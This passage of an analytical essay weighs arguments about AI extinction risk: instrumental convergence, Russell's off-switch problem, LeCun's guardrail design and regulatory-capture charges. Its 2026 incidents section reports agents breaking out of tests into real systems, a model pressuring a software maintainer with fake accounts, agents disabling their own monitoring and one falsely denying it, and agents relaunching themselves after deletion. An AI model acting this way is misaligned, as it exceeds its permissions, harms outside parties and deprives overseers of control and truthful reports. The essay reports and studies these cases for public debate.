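Jordan objects to a different argument, made by Hinton. In an interview with Cerf, Jordan summarised it as the claim that we have worked out how the brain operates, can reproduce it in silicon and copy it as often as we like, and can pool what the copies learn to get exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan said that "None of the steps in this argument is credible".

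Anyone with the file that contains a trained model can copy it, and companies routinely run many copies of the same model at once. It is also standard during training for many copies to process different data in parallel and pool what they learn by combining the resulting adjustments. People cannot do this. A surgeon, for example, cannot pass on twenty years of experience in an afternoon.

Jordan's point about the brain is stronger, since nobody has worked out how the brain works. But Hinton's argument doesn't require AI to learn the way the brain does, and in 2023 he said he had begun to suspect that digital systems learn by a better method. Jordan would have had a better case if he had attacked only the weak step in Hinton's argument, the inference that copies of a model pooling what they learn will lead to exponential growth. A thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots, and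 a thousand researchers do not finish a project a thousand times faster than one.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who is not an AI researcher, raises an objection that would apply to any route to superintelligence. He thinks people who warn of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be increased indefinitely, from animals to dull people to clever people to machines. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

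In October 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. His argument does not depend on a theory of what intelligence is. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human level.

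He also argues that intelligence does behave somewhat like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and non-human primates. AI models show this pattern too. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in either.

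This is a good reply to the claim that "more intelligent" has no meaning when applied to machines, but a weaker reply to the claim that machines will be better at some problems than others. Newer models have more computing power and more data of every kind, so we should expect their scores on different tests to rise together, and a high average is weak evidence of a skill that the tests leave out. Pinker's description would lead us to expect AI that can prove theorems but cannot tidy a kitchen.

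The year's most famous results are also consistent with his remark about observation and experiment, because they were in mathematics, the one science that requires neither. In biology, for example, a researcher with superhuman intelligence would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Pinker's forecasts have held up less well than his concepts. Alexander reminds him that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and that in 2023 he wrote of chatbots, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". In a long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker pointed out that Alexander had forecasts to answer for too. In April 2025 Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. He and his co-authors gave 2027 as their single most likely year, though their median estimates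 were later.

### The predictions against the results of 2026

In June 2023 LeCun told The Hub, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear." He expected more controllable systems, able to reason and plan, to replace them. He also said it was hard enough to get the best AI to run for an hour without crashing.

Three years later OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The model took 88 hours, according to Mukunda (2026) in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same week, according to Bauschard (2026) in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Anthropic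 and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart.

Long proofs are about the worst case for LeCun's formula, because one false step can ruin the whole proof. The commenter on his argument also expected models to find them hardest, since mathematicians do most of their thinking in private. LeCun could correctly reply that these systems check their work and make many attempts, so they are more than a model writing one token after another. But then his formula describes a way of using language models that nobody relies on for difficult work.

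Scores have risen similarly on broader tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, the best model scored 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use software tools. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, though it still fell short of the professional on more than half the projects, all of which can be done at a computer.

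| Prediction | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023: errors doom autoregressive models over long answers | Wrong for mathematics and software |
| LeCun, June 2023: such models will disappear within five years | Open until June 2028, but they still dominate the field |
| Pinker, 2023: doubts that chatbots will improve exponentially | Wrong about the length of software tasks, which doubled roughly every seven months in measurements up to 2025 |
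| Mitchell, June 2023: AI will not replace people in every part of work in the near future | Right so far |
| LeCun, October 2026: machines that handle the physical world will need world models | Open |

LeCun could still win his five-year bet, though he has 18 months left and no replacement for autoregressive models is in sight. The result may also be disputed, because today's reasoning models do some of what he said the replacements would do but are still autoregressive. If they develop a built-in world model by 2028, both sides could claim to have won.

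LeCun has already softened his position somewhat. In Seoul he said that present AI merely replays knowledge that people have accumulated, "except" in mathematics and software development, according to 박지은. These are large exceptions, because most AI research consists of mathematics and software. He has therefore conceded that AI can be original in the two skills it would most need to help build better AI. He also said that engineers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers, though a year earlier he had described the models in his slides as "not controllable".

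The results are little evidence against LeCun's claims about the physical world, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a robot can load a dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen. LeCun has in effect proposed his own test by saying that future robots should be able to carry out actions nobody has trained them to do. If such robots appear, he will have been wrong about what was missing if they run on language models, and right if they run on something like JEPA while language models keep failing.

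It is less clear how reassuring the gap in robotics is. Without capable robots, AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, which is a reason to think extinction is further off than the mathematics suggests. But AI can do enormous damage without robots, through computers and through people who follow its instructions. The premise that present methods won't produce a mind able to threaten anyone was plausible in 2023, but it no longer is for harm that a computer can do.

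Mitchell's current position is more cautious than LeCun's. She told Riley in March 2026 that the speed of progress had surprised her. She agrees with LeCun that making sense of new situations takes a world model, or a collection of them, and does not think language models "yet" have that capacity. She now calls herself agnostic on whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. In August, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was still explaining why AI does not think or reason as people do and calling for better ways to measure what it can do. She may well be right that machines reason differently from us, but they could be dangerous without reasoning as we do.

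## Whether capable machines would seek power, and whether engineers can prevent it

LeCun expects that machines able to harm everyone won't do so, both because they will have no wish to dominate people and because engineers will make them safe before they become powerful.

### The wish to dominate

LeCun made the first argument in September 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, and has repeated it with few changes since. It has four steps:

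1. The wish to dominate is an instinct that evolution gave to social species with hierarchies. Baboons and chimpanzees have it. Orangutans, which are very clever but mostly live alone, do not.
2. Intelligence is therefore separate from the wish to dominate. It helps an animal reach its goals but does not supply them.
3. Machines have not gone through natural selection, so they have only the goals that people give them.
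4. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than people and have no wish to rule them.

LeCun thinks the same is true among humans. He told The Hub that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to be leaders, and that international politics offers plenty of examples.

The animal evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. According to the article, male orangutans sometimes fight over females, and female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. But one intelligent animal without the drive to dominate is enough to show that intelligence does not always bring it, so the second step is sound.

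People who fear AI also accept that intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to rule. Bostrom calls a version of this claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence does not determine its final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the thesis among the premises of the argument that AI is dangerous. By the same reasoning, intelligence does not by itself bring concern for human welfare.

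The third step is weaker. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies already amounts to natural selection among AI systems and will make them selfish. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* similarly argues that systems that are good at spreading themselves will become more numerous. But companies choose which models to keep, which is more like dog breeding than natural selection, and breeders have mostly produced obedient dogs. Hendrycks would have a better case if AI systems were copying themselves without permission. A simpler problem for LeCun is that language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve, so a model could pick up human motives without evolving itself.

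Even if the third step were true, the conclusion would not follow. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, pointed out that a survival instinct might have sources other than evolution.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. One commenter, Elliot Olds, gave what is now the standard reply. A machine doesn't need to want power for its own sake, because power and survival are instrumental goals, which help an agent achieve almost any other goal. For example, a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it can't trade while it is off.

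Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, turned this into a small mathematical problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has a probability p of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1, leaving the person alone gives an expected reward of 1 − p and pressing the button gives 1, so the robot presses the button whenever p is above zero. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

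LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, but the machine in Olds's example never finishes its task, because its goal is to make as much money as possible. LeCun's main reply was that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

A penalty for disabling people solves Russell's problem. Suppose the designers subtract h from the reward if the robot disables anyone. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − h, so the robot leaves the person alone whenever h is larger than p. A penalty greater than 1, the value of the coffee, works no matter how likely the person is to interfere.

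But Zador unintentionally showed how a machine could get around it when he said that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid. In the small problem, the forcefield harms no one, so the robot incurs no penalty and gets the full reward of 1. The designers could penalise forcefields as well, but Richard Mallah, an AI safety researcher, objected that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective.

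LeCun answered that people can correct an objective when problems appear. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after seeing the side effects. Russell thought this supported his own argument, since a company with billions of users had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He suggested both sides could agree that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so objectives must be changeable. He thought the remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change.

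Tarsney explains that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has an instrumental reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Designers therefore can't assume that a capable machine will let them correct it. LeCun expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can influence a child only through teaching and the law.

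Even if a superintelligent machine did turn on people, he argued, they could stop it. It would still be open to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. That comparison also implies that a machine could kill people without being superintelligent. He also said that a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones. This is a bold generalisation, and the specialised machine would need a good objective too.

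LeCun eventually claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell countered with climate change, which nobody designed but many people consider an existential or near-existential threat.

Bengio moderated the exchange and did not yet side with Russell. He said it was unclear whether people could handle the mismatch between machines' goals and human values, but reasonable to think they would learn how. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1% would amount to 8 million expected deaths.

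By May 2023 Bengio was making the argument himself, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He wrote that an AI that has to work out how to reach a goal will set itself subgoals, and that controlling its surroundings is a natural one. One of his examples, an AI that responds to climate change by killing people, is much like the example Ng used later that year.

Bengio's better example was the corporation. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, but that is hard to enforce, so it tells them to make a profit within the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine because it is cheaper than complying, or lobby to change the law. More powerful companies can find more loopholes, and Bengio expects the same of machines. In 2019 LeCun had used corporations to argue the opposite, that humanity has long experience of controlling superhuman entities through laws, though he admitted that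 this occasionally fails.

### From a tendency to a probability

Bengio's essay raises the obvious objection: the fact that harm may follow does not mean that it will. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops it by separating three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore try to get power.
- Many would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

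Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The usual evidence in the argument for extinction supports only the claim that power would be useful for many goals. The argument also has to show that machines will care so little about people that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

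In 2021 Turner and his colleagues tried to supply some of the missing mathematics. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. For example, if agents with random rewards can each end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off, then being off is best for only one agent in ten on average, and the others have a reason to stay on.

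Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine other states, the same counting implies that ten agents in eleven would prefer to enter Dreamland. Either superintelligence is very easy to control or we cannot predict what a machine will want by counting states. The second is far more plausible, so the theorem provides little evidence about real machines.

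Turner has since become more cautious about such results. He now warns against assuming that a trained system pursues its reward, because rewards only shape the habits it acquires in training. He wrote that LeCun and Russell should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, or one that it would learn.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the claim is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because without knowing the agent's goals one can't always say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a scientist with a grant and a mayor with a budget can each do things that the other can't. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. A machine might therefore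 have little reason to seize power while it is weak, but a strong reason once it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Experiments offer some evidence that machines learn goals their makers did not intend, but most examples involve very simple systems. Thorstad cites an agent that was meant to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded for having few visibly dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. He doubts that a language model would misunderstand people so badly. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the quickest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

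### Safe like jet engines

Whether machines would seek power depends largely on how people build them, and LeCun thinks people will build them carefully. He told The Hub that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem". Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, because nobody had built one, and he thinks the same is true of human-level AI. He expects engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed test environment and make them more capable step by step. 박지은 reported that he was still making this case in Seoul in October 2026, arguing that a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over because AI advances gradually in many fields.

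The history of aviation partly supports him, since jet travel became extremely safe even though early jetliners broke up in the air. But two Comets, the first jetliner model, crashed in 1954 before investigators discovered that repeated pressurisation was cracking the fuselage. They had wreckage to examine, and the authorities could ground the remaining planes. If people lost control of a superintelligent machine, they might have no chance to investigate and try again.

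LeCun answers that small failures will come first and engineers will learn from them. This works if a system that behaves well at one level of ability still behaves well at the next. Tarsney's result is a reason to doubt that it will, since a machine in a sandbox has no real chance of absolute power, and tests there may reveal little about what it would do if it had one. Bengio made the related point in 2019 that as tools and organisations become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

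LeCun also says that people will not build what they cannot make safe. His example is nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous. One of these, Project Orion, was an American plan to drive spacecraft with nuclear explosions. It ended in large part because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so the danger did not stop the project until governments agreed on a rule. Countries also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the same decades.

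He told The Hub that there is no incentive to build dangerous machines, because nobody will want them. His opponents think competition creates that incentive. Mallah said in 2019 that there were strong pressures to make money from AI before it was safe enough, and Tegmark told The Hub that commercial pressure had "thrown all our wisdom out the window". Companies connected powerful systems to the internet and taught them to write code, although people had advised against both.

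It is also unclear what calling AI a threat means if engineers are going to deal with it. *Munk AI debate*, a post about the debate in Toronto, compares the threat to fire. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an ordinary resident can call the danger small, but it is an extremely serious problem for the head of the fire department, who has to keep it small. LeCun talks like the resident, although he has spent years thinking about how to design safe AI.

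In his 2023 interview, LeCun conceded that language models scaled up to human level would be "intrinsically unsafe". He did not expect them to reach that level, but companies are still trying to get them there. If they succeed, his view implies that the models will be dangerous, and his rule about unsafe machines implies that companies should stop building them. A safe design would help only if companies switched to it in time.

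### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun does have such a design in mind. He calls it objective-driven AI, and he described its main parts in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It combines a world model with built-in objectives. Asked to fetch coffee, a robot of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. It observes its surroundings and forms a description of their present state.
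2. It considers a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would result.
3. Built-in objectives give each predicted state a cost. One measures how far the robot still is from delivering the coffee. Others, called guardrails, measure things such as danger to people.
4. It adjusts the sequence and tries again, searching for the plan with the lowest total cost that stays within the guardrails.
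5. It carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again.

In symbols, the robot looks for the actions that minimise

total cost = Σ (task cost + guardrail costs),

where the sum runs over all the states that the world model predicts. A plan that involves pushing past someone on the stairs has a high guardrail cost, so the robot waits.

LeCun's design has an advantage over a language model because its guardrails are separate from the request, so rewording the request can't disable them. Engineers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a cleverly worded request can get around the training. Bengio noted in 2023 that people had found ways to do this with ChatGPT within months.

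However, the guardrails can only act on what the world model predicts. If the model leaves out a child behind a door, the guardrails add no penalty to a plan that hits the child with the door. Searching through many plans makes this worse. Some will have a low predicted penalty because the model is wrong about them, and the search does not distinguish these from plans that are safe.

Designers also have to express "danger to people" as a quantity that a program can calculate. LeCun accepts that they can't write down everything in advance, so he wants part of the objective to be trainable, letting people teach the machine how to behave. But the machine would then learn part of its values from examples, as language models do, and may learn the wrong thing.

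In 2019 LeCun suggested that if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could do it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another judges them. Bengio replied that the judges in such systems tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the image-producing network learns, it eventually produces the same thing repeatedly because the judge rates that highly. He still thought the problem was worth working on and might be solvable.

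*Munk AI debate* is harsher, predicting that LeCun's approach would produce machines with "callous disregard for humanity". It also points out how much of his optimism depends on the design. LeCun told The Hub that if bad people had powerful AI, good people would have more powerful AI. Having more powerful AI would not help if nobody knows how to build one that does what good people want.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio proposes a different design, an AI that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use this "Scientist AI" to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. LeCun and Bengio both think that safe AI may be technically possible, but nobody has shown that either proposed system would be safe at human level. LeCun told The Hub, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried," moments after saying that he had not built it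 and did not know whether it worked.

### The agents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that was the first serious test of both of LeCun's arguments. Its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The company wrote that the actions were unintended, "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

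LeCun blamed the people who ran the test. According to Constantin, he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan told Cerf that these were above all "bad engineering practices", and that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

The skeptics have good evidence. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it reported that the guardrails in its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Anthropic traced four other incidents, involving its Claude models, to tests built by a single partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched its records, used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious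 transcripts, and found nothing else as severe.

LeCun's explanation also supports part of Russell's argument. OpenAI asked the agents only to solve a test, and they broke into another company because it helped with the test, which is how Russell's coffee robot behaves. They did not need a wish to dominate anyone, so the break-in could have happened even if LeCun is right about orangutans. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is evidence that agents will sometimes seek forms of power to complete a task, but not that they would seek enough to disempower humanity.

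The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. A poorly isolated test environment does not explain these actions. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which acted this way in about a fifth of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

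The agents went beyond their task, but they did not escape from anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. One can still call the arrangement bad engineering, and the institute has stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment should prevent harm however a model behaves. But it also treats the model's failure to respect its limits as a contributing cause, which LeCun's account leaves out.

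The follow-up experiments weaken the dissenters' case more than the incident itself does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model in simulated versions of the exercise. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

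This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave the right answer when he asked about giving people tumours, but Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when asked and then often did the opposite. A model can correctly identify what people consider wrong without being guided by it, as *Munk AI debate* argued in 2023. Thorstad could fairly reply that attacking a software project is very different from sacrificing humanity.

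Two cases at OpenAI in October arose in internal coding tasks rather than a security test, and the company did not rank them among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In one, an agent that had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat archive took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring and then falsely told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

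Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were trying to escape supervision to do something worse later. Removing the monitoring looks more like the result of misread instructions than a bid for power, although the false denial is harder to excuse. The cases are still a problem for any plan that relies on monitors, including Bengio's, because a monitor is useful only while the agent leaves it running.

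The dissenters' 2026 explanation also undermines their earlier reassurance. In 2019 LeCun compared the warnings to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" he asked. In 2026 he said that many AI laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity, and Jordan called OpenAI's experiments "rather stupid". If they are right, some of the companies closest to building very powerful machines are less careful than LeCun assumed in 2019. Bengio raised this problem in the 2019 exchange, saying that "humans can easily do stupid things" and asking how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous AI.

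Jordan's comparison with chemistry raises the same difficulty. Chemical engineering was a mature profession in 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service. Jordan said that AI companies take such risks partly because they believe the Chinese must be doing the same. He thinks this belief is mistaken, but companies that hold it will still hurry.

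Better sandboxes would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and LeCun is right to demand them. But sandboxes make tests safer, and companies sell agents so that customers can connect them to real files and software. The agents that removed OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing ordinary work.

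## Whether the warnings serve company interests or distract from present harms

Ng and LeCun think the warnings are wrong, and they also say that AI companies profit from them. They accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established firms rather than restrain them. Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Whether these charges are true is a separate question from whether AI could kill everyone.

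### Pulling up the ladder

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Ng listed three groups with a reason to exaggerate the danger. He said large companies wanted licensing or heavy reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors. In his view, non-profits could raise money to fight dangers they had invented, and individuals gained visibility that brought speaking fees. He granted that some people spreading the fear were sincere.

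The competitors he had in mind make open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying that fear of extinction had become "a weapon for lobbyists" against the open-source community. For example, a law might require developers to withdraw any model that proves dangerous. A company that runs its model on its own servers could switch it off, but a company that has published its model couldn't recall the copies. The law would have a real safety purpose but would also remove a rival, so it's often impossible to tell from the text of a rule whether its supporters are motivated by caution or greed.

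On 29 October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, in a post that DailyAI reproduces. He wrote that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe. He criticized his fellow prizewinners Hinton and Bengio less harshly, telling Hinton that the two were "inadvertently helping" such companies. According to VentureBeat, LeCun thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and had an "unwarranted superiority complex".

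LeCun made the charge again when Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models.

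Ng's version of the argument has hardly changed either. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom, for publicity and to shape regulation, and was doing it again. Constantin replied that The Next Web's own reporting on the posts after Coxon's resignation had found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating. The next month, in a letter to readers in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), Ng called fear-mongering an old tactic for winning publicity and influencing investors and politicians. The same issue reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face and built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted, so his newsletter does not treat every alarming story as marketing.

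Jordan told Cerf that the companies' calls to slow down were "theater". In his view, they know they will keep going, and they want to look responsible while controlling the rules themselves. He also suggested that once the companies are on the stock market, they can tell shareholders that they missed a target because they were saving humanity. Jordan gave no evidence for this financial motive, and Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 extinction statement more than three years earlier.

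Jensen Huang of Nvidia agrees with the dissenters about motives. "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons," he said of the company leaders, according to Hong. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports his theory that people were talking about cybersecurity because that industry was about to launch products, and that creating a problem was the best way to get customers to want them.

### Cynical or deluded

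In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its followers consider AI one of the greatest dangers. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said that its followers inside the laboratories suffered from "paranoia" that led to bad decisions.

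His main target was Amodei, whom he called "completely deluded". He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, and they are not a trick. Forlini also cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm, which suggests that their fears were sincere. LeCun called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with Ng's view that companies use the warnings to win publicity.

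The accusations can be partly reconciled. A warning may frighten customers but also help a company with regulators, and people find it easy to believe what suits them. Ball, who thinks the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, says that technology leaders now seem to believe their own myth. They could therefore be sincere and still benefit from the warnings, so proving one would not disprove the other.

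### Warnings from people without a company

Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google, which he had left so that he could speak freely, was a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory." His resignation shows that someone with no company to protect can reach the same conclusion as Altman and Hassabis, though it is not evidence of what either of them wants.

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio and Stuart Russell as university professors and Ng as managing general partner of AI Fund, an investment firm. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent someone too.

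A technology company would also be unlikely to want what Bengio proposes. He and Hinton had asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he said governments should listen to independent voices when they write rules, and called the concentration of power the "number two problem" after existential risk. He and LeCun therefore both worry about the power of some of the same companies.

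In a longer version of his October 2023 post, preserved on the discussion page *Regulate Us!*, LeCun replied that very few academics believed in the doomsday scenarios and called Hinton, Bengio and Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions". Even if he is right, that doesn't explain what the three stand to gain from their warnings.

Ng's list of motives could apply to Bengio, who founded a non-profit, and Hinton, who has become much more famous. But dissenters also appear on television and give paid talks. Nearly everyone in the argument belongs to a company or charity or has an audience, so these motives don't help us tell who is exaggerating.

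Jordan made an exception for Bengio, who he said "takes action" on safety. He was harsher about young employees who resign, saying they claim to give up money but already have their stock options. This conflicts with Mills's report that Coxon gave up his equity.

### The dissenters' own interests

When LeCun accused other companies of lobbying against open models, he worked for Meta, the best-known company that published them. He oversaw the development of its Llama language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). Rules against open models would have hurt Meta, and Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* summed up LeCun's position as "Please don't regulate us, we aren't worthy". LeCun drew the connection to his employer himself, writing that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was publishing its models and not lying about existential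 risk.

LeCun now has a different interest, his startup AMI Labs. It reached a valuation of $3.5 billion in March 2026, and its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company's strategy assumes that language models will not lead to human-level AI, so if they do, its investors have backed the wrong technology.

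Ng's financial interests are harder to assess. He founded AI Fund in 2017 and joined Amazon's board in April 2024 (Fortune, *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors*, 2024). Start-ups of the kind he invests in would suffer most if large companies shut out new competitors. Amazon, though, has invested heavily in the companies he accuses. It agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Ties With Up to $25 Billion Investment*), two months after agreeing to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI (Business Chief, *How US$25bn from Amazon Can Advance Anthropic's AI Strategy*). A licensing law that protected Anthropic and OpenAI could make Amazon money, while a forced slowdown could cost it a great deal. Ng's newsletter disclosed his board seat in *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article about an earlier Amazon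 investment in Anthropic.

There is decent evidence that money did not create these opinions. In 2019, years before Llama, LeCun published his argument about the wish to dominate, and he kept making it after he left Meta. That is the same kind of evidence as Hinton's departure from Google and deserves the same weight. Jordan works at a public research institute and Melanie Mitchell at a non-profit one, so neither has an obvious commercial reason to play down the danger. Huang has a very obvious one, because a slowdown in AI would reduce sales of his company's chips.

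### What a motive tells us

Pointing to someone's motive does not refute their argument. Readers can check for themselves whether Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to press the button and whether Ng's multiplication is sound, and the answers do not depend on who pays Russell's salary or what Ng invests in.

Testimony is different. When an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction above 10%, partly on the basis of work inside the company, outsiders can't check it and have to decide how much to trust the speaker. What matters is how much likelier the warning would be if the speaker had good evidence of danger than if not:

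odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, given good evidence) / P(warning, given no good evidence)

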